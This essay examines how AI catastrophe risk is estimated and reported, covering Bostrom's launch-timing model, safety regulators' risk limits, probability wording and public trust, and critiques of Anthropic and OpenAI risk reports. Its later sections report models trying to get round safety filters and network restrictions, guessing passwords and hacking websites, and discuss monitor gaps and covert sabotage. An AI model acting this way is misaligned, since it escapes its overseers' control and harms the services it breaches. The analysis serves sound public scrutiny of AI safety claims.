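Nearly all of that 97% comes from the 1,400 years. If everyone alive today gained the ten years that LEAP expects by 2100, the comparison would be between 40 years and 50, and the break-even risk would be 20%. Bostrom also observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, although it would leave their expected lifespan unchanged. When he assumes that each extra year is worth slightly less than the one before, the best wait in his model is somewhat longer.

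Waiting to launch can improve people's chances. Suppose the risk is 20% today, and a year of safety research would reduce it to 15%. About one person in 40 would die of other causes during that year. Launching now gives people an 80% chance of reaching the new era, and waiting a year gives them 97.5% × 85%, or 82.9%. If a second year reduced the risk only to 13%, the chance would fall to 82.7%, so the best delay would be one year.

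Under most of his assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best delay is less than ten years. The best delay is short if safety research progresses very quickly, because people don't need to wait long, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they can study the finished system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. If other medical advances cut age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year delay would cause fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now.

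He lists several ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt the military, other countries might continue in secret, computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends, or a temporary pause might become permanent. These dangers are real, but most of them depend on how governments design and enforce the pause, so they are stronger reasons to design it well than to reject it.

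The largest omission is future people. Suppose the future would hold 100 people for each person alive today, and a year's delay would lower the extinction risk by one percentage point. For every 1,000 people alive now, 25 lives would be lost to the delay, but it would save 1% of 101,000 present and future lives, or 1,010. In the online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this too but left it for later work. His 97% therefore reflects only the interests of people alive today, and it would be wrong to quote it as the risk that humanity ought to accept.

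### Who gains and who takes the risk

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. But a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first, whereas launching superintelligence would affect all eight billion people, including those who refused.

Bostrom notes that old and seriously ill people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Poorer people may also have more to gain. In Jones's first model with a yearly risk of 2%, a person with average American consumption should want to stop at once, because her ratio of 6 is above the limit of 5. Someone with half that consumption has a ratio of 2.5 and should want to continue, as long as she gets her share of the growth.

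The gains from AI might not reach everyone. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the forecast for rapid progress is that the richest tenth of Americans will own 80% of the wealth by 2050, according to Son Dakika. How much a person gains affects how much risk they should accept. In the one-step version of the calculation, with a risk aversion of 2, someone who becomes ten times as rich has a break-even risk of 13%, so they should accept a 5% risk of extinction. The break-even risk is only 1.5% for someone who becomes 10% richer, who would need a rise in consumption of about 46% to accept the same 5% risk.

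If a few people gain enough from advanced AI, average expected well-being rises even when most people would be better off without the gamble of developing it. Whoever publishes an estimate should therefore give separate results for rich and poor and for old and young. A government could also promise in advance to share the gains, which would give more people a reason to agree to the gamble.

According to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the 272 experts in the Delphi study said AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. They expected users and the general public to suffer most of the harm but to have little power to prevent it.

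### Setting a limit on risk

Safety regulators often handle this problem by limiting the risk that anyone may impose on others. Britain's Health and Safety Executive normally considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 intolerable for workers. The limit for the public is 1 in 10,000, partly because workers choose their jobs and get paid for them, while people who live near a chemical plant may get nothing from it. The regulator considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

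Converting AI forecasts into a yearly risk for one person makes them comparable with these limits. The catastrophe in LEAP's forecasts would kill at least one person in ten, so a 5% chance of it by 2050 gives each person at least a 0.5% chance of dying, spread over about 24 years.

| Limit or forecast | Yearly risk of death for one person |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: more than 10% chance of extinction in ten years | More than 1 in 100 |
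| UK limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| LEAP median, rapid progress | At least 1 in 5,000 |
| UK limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| LEAP median, slow progress | At least 1 in 25,000 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in 1,000,000 |

With rapid progress, the LEAP median is about twice the British limit for the public. With slow progress, it is below the limit but far above the level at which a regulator would stop asking for improvements. These limits were meant for accidents that leave most of society intact. A person's risk is the same whether a thousand people die in separate accidents or in one, but regulators usually demand stricter standards for a single accident that kills many people, and they have never set a standard for extinction.

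American nuclear regulators adopted a different kind of goal in 1986. A nuclear power plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident or to their risk of dying of cancer. If about 1 in 2,000 Americans dies in an accident each year, the accident goal allows the plant to add an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. The regulators also use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years.

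The effect of such a limit depends on whether it applies to one plant or a whole industry. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the Delphi study, told MIT Sloan that the nuclear and aviation industries would not tolerate risks as high as the study's 10%. That is surely true for a single reactor, but across the nuclear industry, Chernobyl and Fukushima each probably cost more than the study's threshold of $100 billion. Two such accidents in about 70 years of nuclear power imply a chance of roughly one in seven for any five-year period, and many countries still run reactors. An AI regulator would have to decide whether its limit covers one model, one company or all of AI. Twenty companies that each kept their extinction risk to 1% would together create a risk of up to 20%.

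In Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say at what point the risks from their models would become intolerable. Most have since published capability thresholds, which are abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would lead the company to add protections or withhold the model. A threshold doesn't really limit a company that can change it when a model reaches it. An opinion article in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, claims that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure.

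The main objection to setting limits on risk itself is that nobody can estimate an AI risk precisely enough to tell whether it exceeds the limit. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford accepted much of this objection in 2024 and proposed that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in practice. Testers can check what a model can do more easily than they can calculate the chance of a disaster. Somebody still has to judge how much a capability adds to the risk, but outsiders can then see and question that judgment.

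As with the $50 billion safety measure, a wide range is a problem only if it includes the limit. Estimates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 a year fall on both sides of the British limit for the public, so the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Neither the regulator nor the company can prove its case from these estimates. The company can go ahead if the regulator has to show that the risk is too high, but must stop if the company itself has to show that the risk is low enough. Nuclear plant operators have to make the safety case themselves, so they have a reason to pay for research that narrows the range.

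## How should an estimate and its uncertainty be reported?

A forecaster who thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe can publish the number or call the catastrophe "very unlikely". According to *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), most people prefer words because words feel natural and a precise number can make a guess look more exact than it is. But readers interpret the same words very differently, and writers tend not to notice this.

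### Words with fixed meanings

Two organisations have tried to solve this by giving each word a numerical range. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets out its scale in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). US intelligence analysts follow the scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

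| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

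An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report but only "unlikely" in an IPCC climate report. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 0.5% chance fits all three of its lowest terms.

Neither the IPCC scale nor the American one suits AI catastrophes, because most estimates fall near the bottom. The median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, gives a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Both are "very unlikely" on the IPCC scale, which hides a fivefold difference. The American scale has no term for the panel's 0.08% estimate for 2030.

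The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which measures how good the evidence is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into one of five levels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is not a probability. We might give a 50% chance both to a fair coin landing heads and to one of two unknown teams winning a match, but we can be far more confident in the estimate for the coin. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

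American intelligence analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. For example, "We have low confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely" sounds like a warning that one is likely, although the analyst may only mean that the evidence is thin.

The two standards would handle the probability of an AI catastrophe differently. Under the IPCC's guidance, a report should give an event a probability only if confidence is high or very high, so LEAP's figures probably wouldn't qualify. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the report should state that and explain what the outcome depends on. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, and lets them give a likelihood with low confidence. ODNI's approach seems better for AI because people will quote numbers from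 interviews anyway, and a number with a method and a warning is an improvement on those.

### What readers think the words mean

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. The volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind in each. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the IPCC's table defining the terms whenever they liked. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside each term, with one group shown the IPCC's own range and the other a narrower one.

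The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean a probability of less than 10%, but people who read the term in sentences without numbers gave it a median reading of 33%. When a numerical range appeared beside the term, the median fell to 17%. Across the four main terms, adding ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%.

Confusing double negatives in some of the sentences probably don't explain much of the error, because Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. The researchers had reworded four sentences to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and three of the four contained double negatives, such as a claim that cyclones were unlikely not to become more intense.

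A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Budescu reports that people in every sample read the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Showing people the numbers as well helped, but most still misread the terms. The share who read them as intended rose from 27% to 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

Budescu also suggests changing the ranges to match what people already think the words mean. In British and Australian samples, this raised the share of matching answers from 26% to about 40%. It would be a poor solution for AI, though, because "very unlikely" would then cover an even wider range of small risks.

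Misreadings of this kind would exaggerate the danger. If a forecaster calls a 5% risk "very unlikely" and people read that as 33%, the risk sounds more than six times as high as she meant. She could say instead that humanity will "very likely" avoid the catastrophe, but the median reading of "very likely" without numbers was 86%, which leaves a risk of 14%. The same 5% could therefore give very different impressions, though readers may react differently to a sentence about extinction than to one about heat waves.

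The wording of a probability can also mislead, since a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. The IPCC's guidance recommends giving both figures. An estimate for AI should state the second figure as carefully as the first. A 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 means a 95% chance of no catastrophe of that size by then, which is very different from a 95% chance that things go well.

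### Does admitting uncertainty reduce trust?

Officials and scientists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain a number is. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people. The online experiments used British samples, and the last experiment used readers of the BBC News website.

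In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
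|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

In this experiment, the verbal warning reduced trust in both the number and the writers, while the range had no clear effect on either. When the researchers combined the results of their first four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Admitting uncertainty never significantly increased trust.

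The verbal warning was much less informative than the range, since "somewhat higher or lower" could mean 1% or 50%. The experiments therefore show that a vague warning reduces trust, but a precise warning in words might reduce it less.

Small differences in format also affected trust. In the third experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding "range between 17,000 and 215,000" didn't significantly reduce trust in the numbers, but "±99,000" did, although it gives the same information. Giving only the range also reduced trust. Calling the figure "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that the figure was uncertain. The safest format is a central figure followed by both ends of the range.

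The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more political subject, and a sample chosen to represent the British population. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they didn't react differently to the uncertainty. In the fifth, 1,531 people read a live BBC News article on unemployment. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much.

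These experiments were about present facts, while AI estimates are about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested both in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly reduced trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. In a second experiment, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges had similarly little effect whether the figures were current Covid deaths or projections. However, Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths said they trusted scientists less.

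AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concludes from the 2020 experiments that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers. That is probably right for AI too, but the evidence is indirect. The top of the Covid range was 3.4 times the bottom, while the two groups' median estimates in the 2023 study of disagreement about AI initially differed by a factor of 250. Readers may also trust a hospital statistic with a wide range because they know it is based on a count of patients, and there is no such count of AI catastrophes.

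Readers may also fail to notice how wide such a range is. In the second of the 2020 experiments, doubling the width of a number's range didn't make people consider the number more uncertain. A forecaster who publishes "0.1% to 25%" should therefore add that the top figure is 250 times the bottom one. Readers who then trust the central figure less have understood it correctly.

### Four choices that change how a figure sounds

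**Percentages or frequencies.** Someone who hears about a 5% chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity may think that 5% of people will die. Writing "In 5 out of 100 futures like this one, AI kills at least a tenth of humanity" prevents that mistake, but it can sound as though somebody has counted futures. Writers should also use the same denominator when they compare risks. LEAP's estimates for 2030 are 1 in 1,250 with slow progress and 1 in 100 with rapid progress, and a hurried reader may think the first risk is larger because 1,250 is the larger number. Writing them as 8 in 10,000 and 100 in 10,000 is clearer.

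**Yearly or cumulative risk.** If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over ten years is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%, a year. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is slightly too low because the risk in later years applies only if nothing happened in the earlier ones. The error is much larger for high risks. An 80% risk over ten years is about 14.9% a year, but dividing by ten gives 8%.

The same constant risk can be reported as about 1% a year, 10% a decade or 65% a century. A campaigner could choose the last figure and a company the first, and both would be accurate. But few people expect the risk from AI to stay constant. LEAP's medians for rapid progress imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year for the rest of the century, so an average for the century would hide the higher yearly risk before 2050. A report should first give the cumulative risk by a stated date,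 and add a yearly figure only where readers need to compare it with another yearly risk.

Comparing an estimate of AI risk with a familiar risk helps people grasp its size. LEAP's estimate of 5% by 2050, for example, implies that each person has at least a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying from AI per year, slightly more than the world's average risk of dying on the roads. But this also makes the AI risk sound familiar and acceptable, and treats an opinion like a count of actual deaths. It is fairer to compare the estimate with another from the same people. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause.

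The Institute's dashboard puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12.3%. Nobody can distinguish 12.3% from 12.4% here, so it would be more honest to report "about 12%" or even "about 10%". Budescu and colleagues recommend making the message as precise as the evidence. Rounding can also go too far, since "less than 1%" could mean 0.9% or 0.0009%. One significant figure is usually enough for the public, and a data file can give the exact values for people who want to track small changes.

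### Three uncertainties in one range

A published range can combine each expert's own uncertainty, disagreement between experts and doubts about the method. These need different responses, so readers should be able to tell them apart.

Suppose two panels of three experts estimate the same risk. Each expert gives a central figure and a range.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 5% (0.5–40%) | 1% (0.5–2%) |
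| Second expert | 5% (0.5–40%) | 5% (3–8%) |
| Third expert | 5% (0.5–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Published summary | 5% (0.5–40%) | 5% (0.5–40%) |

The summaries are identical, but everyone on Panel A is unsure, while everyone on Panel B is fairly sure that the others are wrong. New research might lead everyone on Panel A to change their estimates. For Panel B, it would be better to find out which assumptions the experts disagree on. A chart can show the difference by plotting each expert's range as a horizontal line and their central figure as a dot. For a panel of several hundred, the publisher could show how the central figures are distributed and, separately, how wide a typical expert's range is.

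Neither display shows whether the method works. Everyone on a panel could give an estimate of 5% with a narrow range and still be wrong because they all believed the same bad argument. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from not understanding how a system works, and most of the uncertainty about superintelligent AI is of this kind.

The publisher can show uncertainty about the method by printing the results of other methods underneath the main figure. For a catastrophe by 2050, the median estimate from four AI models on the Institute's dashboard was 6%, while the human experts on LEAP gave 2% on a similar question. If the main figure is 2%, readers should see the 6% too. The publisher could also ask half the panel for percentages and the other half for odds, and report any difference.

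Another way is to discount the experts' evidence, as Lohn proposes. Suppose an expert is 20% certain of a catastrophe and 80% certain that there won't be one, but an analyst considers her only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6% as evidence for a catastrophe, 24% as evidence against it and 70% as ignorance. The ratio between the first two hasn't changed, so Lohn's formula still gives a probability of 20%, but readers can see how little evidence supports it. The publisher should say who chose the 30%.

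The publisher should also say what kind of probability the number is. This isn't always clear even in climate science. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that the IPCC calculates its likelihoods with two kinds of statistics, and argues that these likelihoods express only how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. For a survey about AI, "the median of the experts' opinions" is a short and accurate description of the number.

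### A one-page estimate

LEAP's forecast from May and June 2026 has enough detail to fill most of a one-page public estimate.

| | |
|---|---|
| **Event** | Within some five-year period, AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the people who were alive when the period began |
| **Date** | By 2050 |
| **Condition** | AI progress is rapid, so that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks |
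| **Central figure** | 5%, or 5 in 100 (if progress is slow, 1%, or 1 in 100) |
| **Method** | Median of individual survey answers, 19 May to 10 June 2026. These are opinions, and nobody has tested the method on events of this kind |
| **Respondents** | Experts on LEAP, including AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. Number of answers: to be added |
| **Spread** | To be added: the middle half of the answers, the lowest and highest tenths, and the typical width of one expert's range |
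| **Strongest dissent** | Smaller disasters would frighten governments into imposing protections before a tenth of humanity died |
| **Benefits under the same condition** | 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (1.65 million if progress is slow); 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 |
| **What would change the figure** | A major government blocks the release of a dangerous AI system, or a deadly AI accident leads to no new safeguards |
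| **Next revision** | June 2027, or within a month of either event above |

The page has two gaps because the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post doesn't give the number of answers or their spread. The page shouldn't be published until it includes both. The spread might also show that someone put the risk at 40%, in which case that person's reasons should appear beside the sceptical dissent.

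The last two rows are suggestions, and the Institute would have to ask the panel whether those events would change the estimate. American intelligence analysts already have to name signs that would alter their judgments and explain any change from earlier reports. The signs also need precise definitions. For example, LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order resembles the event in the question, but the Institute didn't count it because Anthropic had already released the models.

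Readers also need to know whether the condition is coming true. One sign might be the cybercrime losses the FBI reports each year, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2028 is $35 billion if AI progress is slow and $50 billion if it is rapid. These figures would be weak evidence by themselves, since losses also depend on how well people defend themselves, but anyone can look up the FBI's reports.

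The page gives no overall probability, because that figure depends on how likely rapid progress is. A reader who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would get an overall probability of 2.2%.

Most people will see only a sentence or two in the news, so the publisher should write those sentences too:

> The median expert on a forecasting panel estimates that if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, there is a 5% chance that it will directly cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median estimate is 1%.

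The first sentence is long because it has to include the event, the date and the condition. Journalists often cut text from the end, so if these were split across several sentences, one could easily be lost. "By 2050" is also harder to misreport than "within the next decade", the phrase that caused trouble with Hubinger's estimate. A headline has to be shorter, but "5% risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid, experts say" still includes the date and the condition. Only the size of the catastrophe has to be explained in the article.

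## Who should produce the estimate, and what must they disclose?

Whoever writes a public estimate of AI risk should be able to see the evidence, have little to gain from the answer, and face consequences for getting it wrong, but nobody meets all three conditions.

| Producer | What it can see | What it may gain | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Unreleased models, training records, internal incidents | Sales, investment, lighter rules | Its board, and regulators where a law applies |
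| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | Continued access and future work | Other scientists, if it publishes its evidence |
| Forecasting institute | Mostly published material | Grants and a reputation for accuracy | Anyone who scores its short-term forecasts |
| Government | Whatever the law lets it demand | Growth, military advantage, votes | Voters and courts |
| International panel | Mostly published research | Influence with governments | Reviewers and member countries |

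The companies have the best evidence and the most to gain, so it makes sense to divide the work. Companies should publish their evidence, evaluators should test it and add their own, and an independent institute should ask a panel for probabilities. Only governments can force a company to disclose information it wants to withhold.

### What Anthropic means by "very low"

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned actions by its models, such as secretly sabotaging safety research, as "very low". Three weeks later, in its August Risk Report, it rated the risk "low", and it gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same rating in September.

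It is hard to tell exactly which event these ratings cover. Anthropic describes actions that "irreversibly and substantially" raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. If an AI corrupted a safety test and raised the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 6%, readers would disagree about whether that increase was substantial. Anthropic also sets no deadline for the later catastrophe. Its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6 excluded threats in which people's deliberate harmful actions play a central part.

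The ratings apply only to models that already exist, so they don't conflict with Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years.

Part of the evidence for Opus 5's rating comes from monitoring its use inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model tried to get round a safety filter or network restriction or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. An early version that had accidentally lost access to a service tried to log back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic doesn't think such actions pose a significant risk, because the model was trying to finish its task and the monitoring found no deliberate sabotage. The 0.01% figure is a measured frequency of attempts to get round rules, but nobody knows how many such attempts it would take to cause a catastrophe.

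The rating also depends on earlier ratings. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated "very low", and that its tendencies were no more worrying. Fable 5's rating built on the one for Claude Mythos Preview, whose risk Anthropic had called very low but higher than for previous models. A mistake about Mythos Preview could therefore affect all three ratings.

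### Can a probability be recovered?

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the reasoning in the August report. Anthropic separates misalignment it already knows about from unknown kinds, and unknown kinds that appear in many situations from those that appear only in particular ones. The risk from each is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

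Anthropic uses words instead of numbers in this formula. It considers severe, unknown misalignment across many situations "very unlikely", and thinks people would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe. If "very unlikely" means 0.1% to 10%, the chance that prevention fails is 20% to 50%, and this misalignment always leads to a catastrophe unless somebody prevents it, then the risk is between 0.02% and 5%. Readers can't narrow that 250-fold range because Anthropic hasn't given its words numerical meanings. Mowshowitz also knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

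Readers can't learn much from the change from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain, partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating therefore combines the likelihood of harm with Anthropic's confidence in its own argument, whereas the IPCC reports likelihood and confidence on separate scales. If Anthropic had instead changed an estimate of "1 in 10,000, and at most 1 in 1,000" to "1 in 10,000, and at most 1 in 100", readers would have seen that only the upper limit had moved.

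Journalists can also lose the distinction. Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", but Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported it as "low, but not negligible". Six months later, Anthropic's new rating differed from its old one only in dropping the word "very".

In the August report, Anthropic writes that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" for the danger of AI automating AI research. That admission is honest, but the lack of consensus is a reason to publish several numbers instead of none. If ten senior researchers gave answers from 0.1% to 20%, the spread would be more informative than a word that all ten could accept.

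### Would the company notice?

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that its models lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to plan or carry out harmful actions without the company's monitors detecting them. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong. The reactor with two pumps has the same weakness, since one fault could disable both.

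Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI. Its monitoring of everyday use also has gaps. One stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Researchers then read about 50 records a week.

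Anthropic has also been wrong about its own safeguards. It uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic published its February Risk Report during those months, before it noticed the gap. It later raised the February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes this change as quiet.

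Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But anyone who uses a company's description of its safeguards to estimate risk has to allow for the chance that the description is wrong.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people using the model. METR considered the survey too small and too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

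METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because its own later tests had found the model incapable of such work, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The Lewis review of reactor risk was similarly mixed, approving of the method but not the stated uncertainty.

In a separate review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but called several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no one has when deciding whether to release a model.

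These reviews are voluntary. Anthropic (2025) included one by METR in its first pilot risk report, but under its current policy it promises only to "work towards" comprehensive outside review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, could have asked for a review of the August report, but Mowshowitz says it had not.

### OpenAI's levels measure something else

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls the system card for that 2026 model "stingy" by comparison. He is only one reader, and a longer system card isn't necessarily better, but a shorter one gives outsiders less to check.

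OpenAI's ratings also differ from Anthropic's because they describe what a model could do, not how likely it is to cause harm. Under the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a clearer threshold than Anthropic's "significantly harmful outcomes". But a "High" model behind strong safeguards might be less dangerous than a weaker model without any. Readers therefore can't conclude from a "High" from OpenAI and a "low" from Anthropic that OpenAI's model is riskier, and they can't get a probability from either rating.

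### Produce the evidence first

After a series of incidents in 2026, several AI leaders proposed that outsiders verify the companies' safety commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, replies that there isn't yet much to verify, because the companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests.

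She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the danger, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgment on difficult questions.

An example shows how much this could add. Nobody can check a bare statement that an AI doesn't sabotage its work. Suppose a company instead publishes that a monitor read 100,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no sabotage, and that it catches 60% of the sabotage that testers plant. An outsider can then calculate, with 95% confidence, that the AI sabotages fewer than about

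3 / (0.6 × 100,000) = 1 in 20,000 sessions.

She can also see how the calculation could fail. Real sabotage may be harder to catch than the planted kind, or the AI may wait for a more important occasion.

Cotra expects three benefits from disclosure. First, companies would learn from one another's published details, which legal and social barriers make difficult to share in private. Researchers at these companies already read each other's system cards, but often find too little detail to copy a method. Second, outside scientists could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have less to gain from fast development than the companies do. Third, readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

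This last benefit may be the most important because AI safety testing has no universal standards, as Andrew Strait, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press. Some companies have offered to let evaluators work inside them. Conrad Stosz, whose organisation tests models for several of these companies, said it was unclear whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly on terms that preserve their independence. If evaluators publish their evidence, readers can at least see what they weren't able to examine.

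Cotra admits that evaluators have limited time and have to remove some commercial secrets. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Publishing evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. The sceptics and concerned experts who spent eight weeks reading the same material in 2023 barely changed their estimates. But much of that material was theoretical, and measurements of real systems might persuade more people.

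### Secrets and dangerous details

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 system card that AI has not yet doubled the overall pace of its progress. A sustained doubling would cross one of the company's risk thresholds. Anthropic publishes only a few of the measurements behind this claim, "for competitive reasons". It could publish a range, such as 1.3 to 1.7 times the normal pace, without explaining how it achieved the speed-up. It could also release the details a year later, when they would be less useful to a competitor.

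Publishing details of security measures is riskier. Anthropic admits that its monitoring misses some activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. An exact list of the gaps would help attackers, and future models might learn it from their training data. An evaluator could test the monitoring privately and publish the share of planted attacks that the monitoring caught.

Companies can publish important results from biological weapons evaluations without revealing how to make a weapon. For example, according to the Opus 5 system card, the model scored 0.59 on a test of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

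A company shouldn't have the final say on what is too sensitive to publish, because embarrassing evidence can look sensitive too. An outside reviewer should read the full version and state whether the withheld parts would change the conclusion.

### What the law requires

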